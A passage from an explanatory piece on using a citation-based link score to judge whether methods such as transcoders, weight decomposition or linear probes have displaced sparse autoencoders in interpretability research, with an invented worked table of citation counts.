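A reader would have to record why each paper ran sparse autoencoders. Recording only which methods each paper runs would help with circuits, but it isn't enough here, because both AxBench and Kantamneni and colleagues ran sparse autoencoders to compare them with something else. In the invented example, the share of citing papers that use the method for their own purposes falls from 91% to 60% and then 33%, which shows the retreat clearly.

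### What a successor would need

A successor counts as having displaced sparse autoencoders only if its founding paper cites the paper by Huben and colleagues, or another paper that represents the method. Later papers must also cite the successor without the older paper, and few can continue to cite the older paper alone. The score for a single citation link, which compares papers that cite only the successor with papers that cite both, reflects all three conditions. The next table applies this score to three invented stages, each with 400 later papers.

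| Stage | Successor only | Both | Older paper only | Link score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The successor is new | 20 | 80 | 300 | -0.15 |
| Researchers are switching | 150 | 100 | 150 | 0.125 |
| The successor has taken over | 320 | 40 | 40 | 0.7 |

It may be hard for transcoders to reach the last row, because they share so much with sparse autoencoders that authors have good reason to cite both. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo, Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose published "Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability". The 2026 paper on masked regularization, itself an attempt to improve sparse autoencoders, cites both that paper and Huben and colleagues, so it counts in the "both" column for that pair. Weight decomposition has a better chance of a high score, since its users could eventually explain it without mentioning autoencoders.

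Linear probes did best in most of the comparisons in 2025, but the index could never score them as the successor to sparse autoencoders. Probes date from 2016 at the latest, and Alain and Bengio could not have cited a paper from 2023. Because a focal paper's predecessors are nearly always older than it is, the index cannot show that researchers have gone back to an earlier method. A new paper on probes could displace sparse autoencoders in the index's sense, but only if it cited work on them. Smith and colleagues compared the two methods directly, so their work would be a natural candidate if a citation database had a record of it.

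Even a link score of 0.7 would leave some doubt. If sparse dictionaries became so familiar that authors stopped citing a source for them, a successor built on the same idea would appear to have replaced sparse autoencoders. A yearly count of papers that train or use sparse autoencoders for their own purposes would help settle the question, because the count should fall if the successor really has replaced them.
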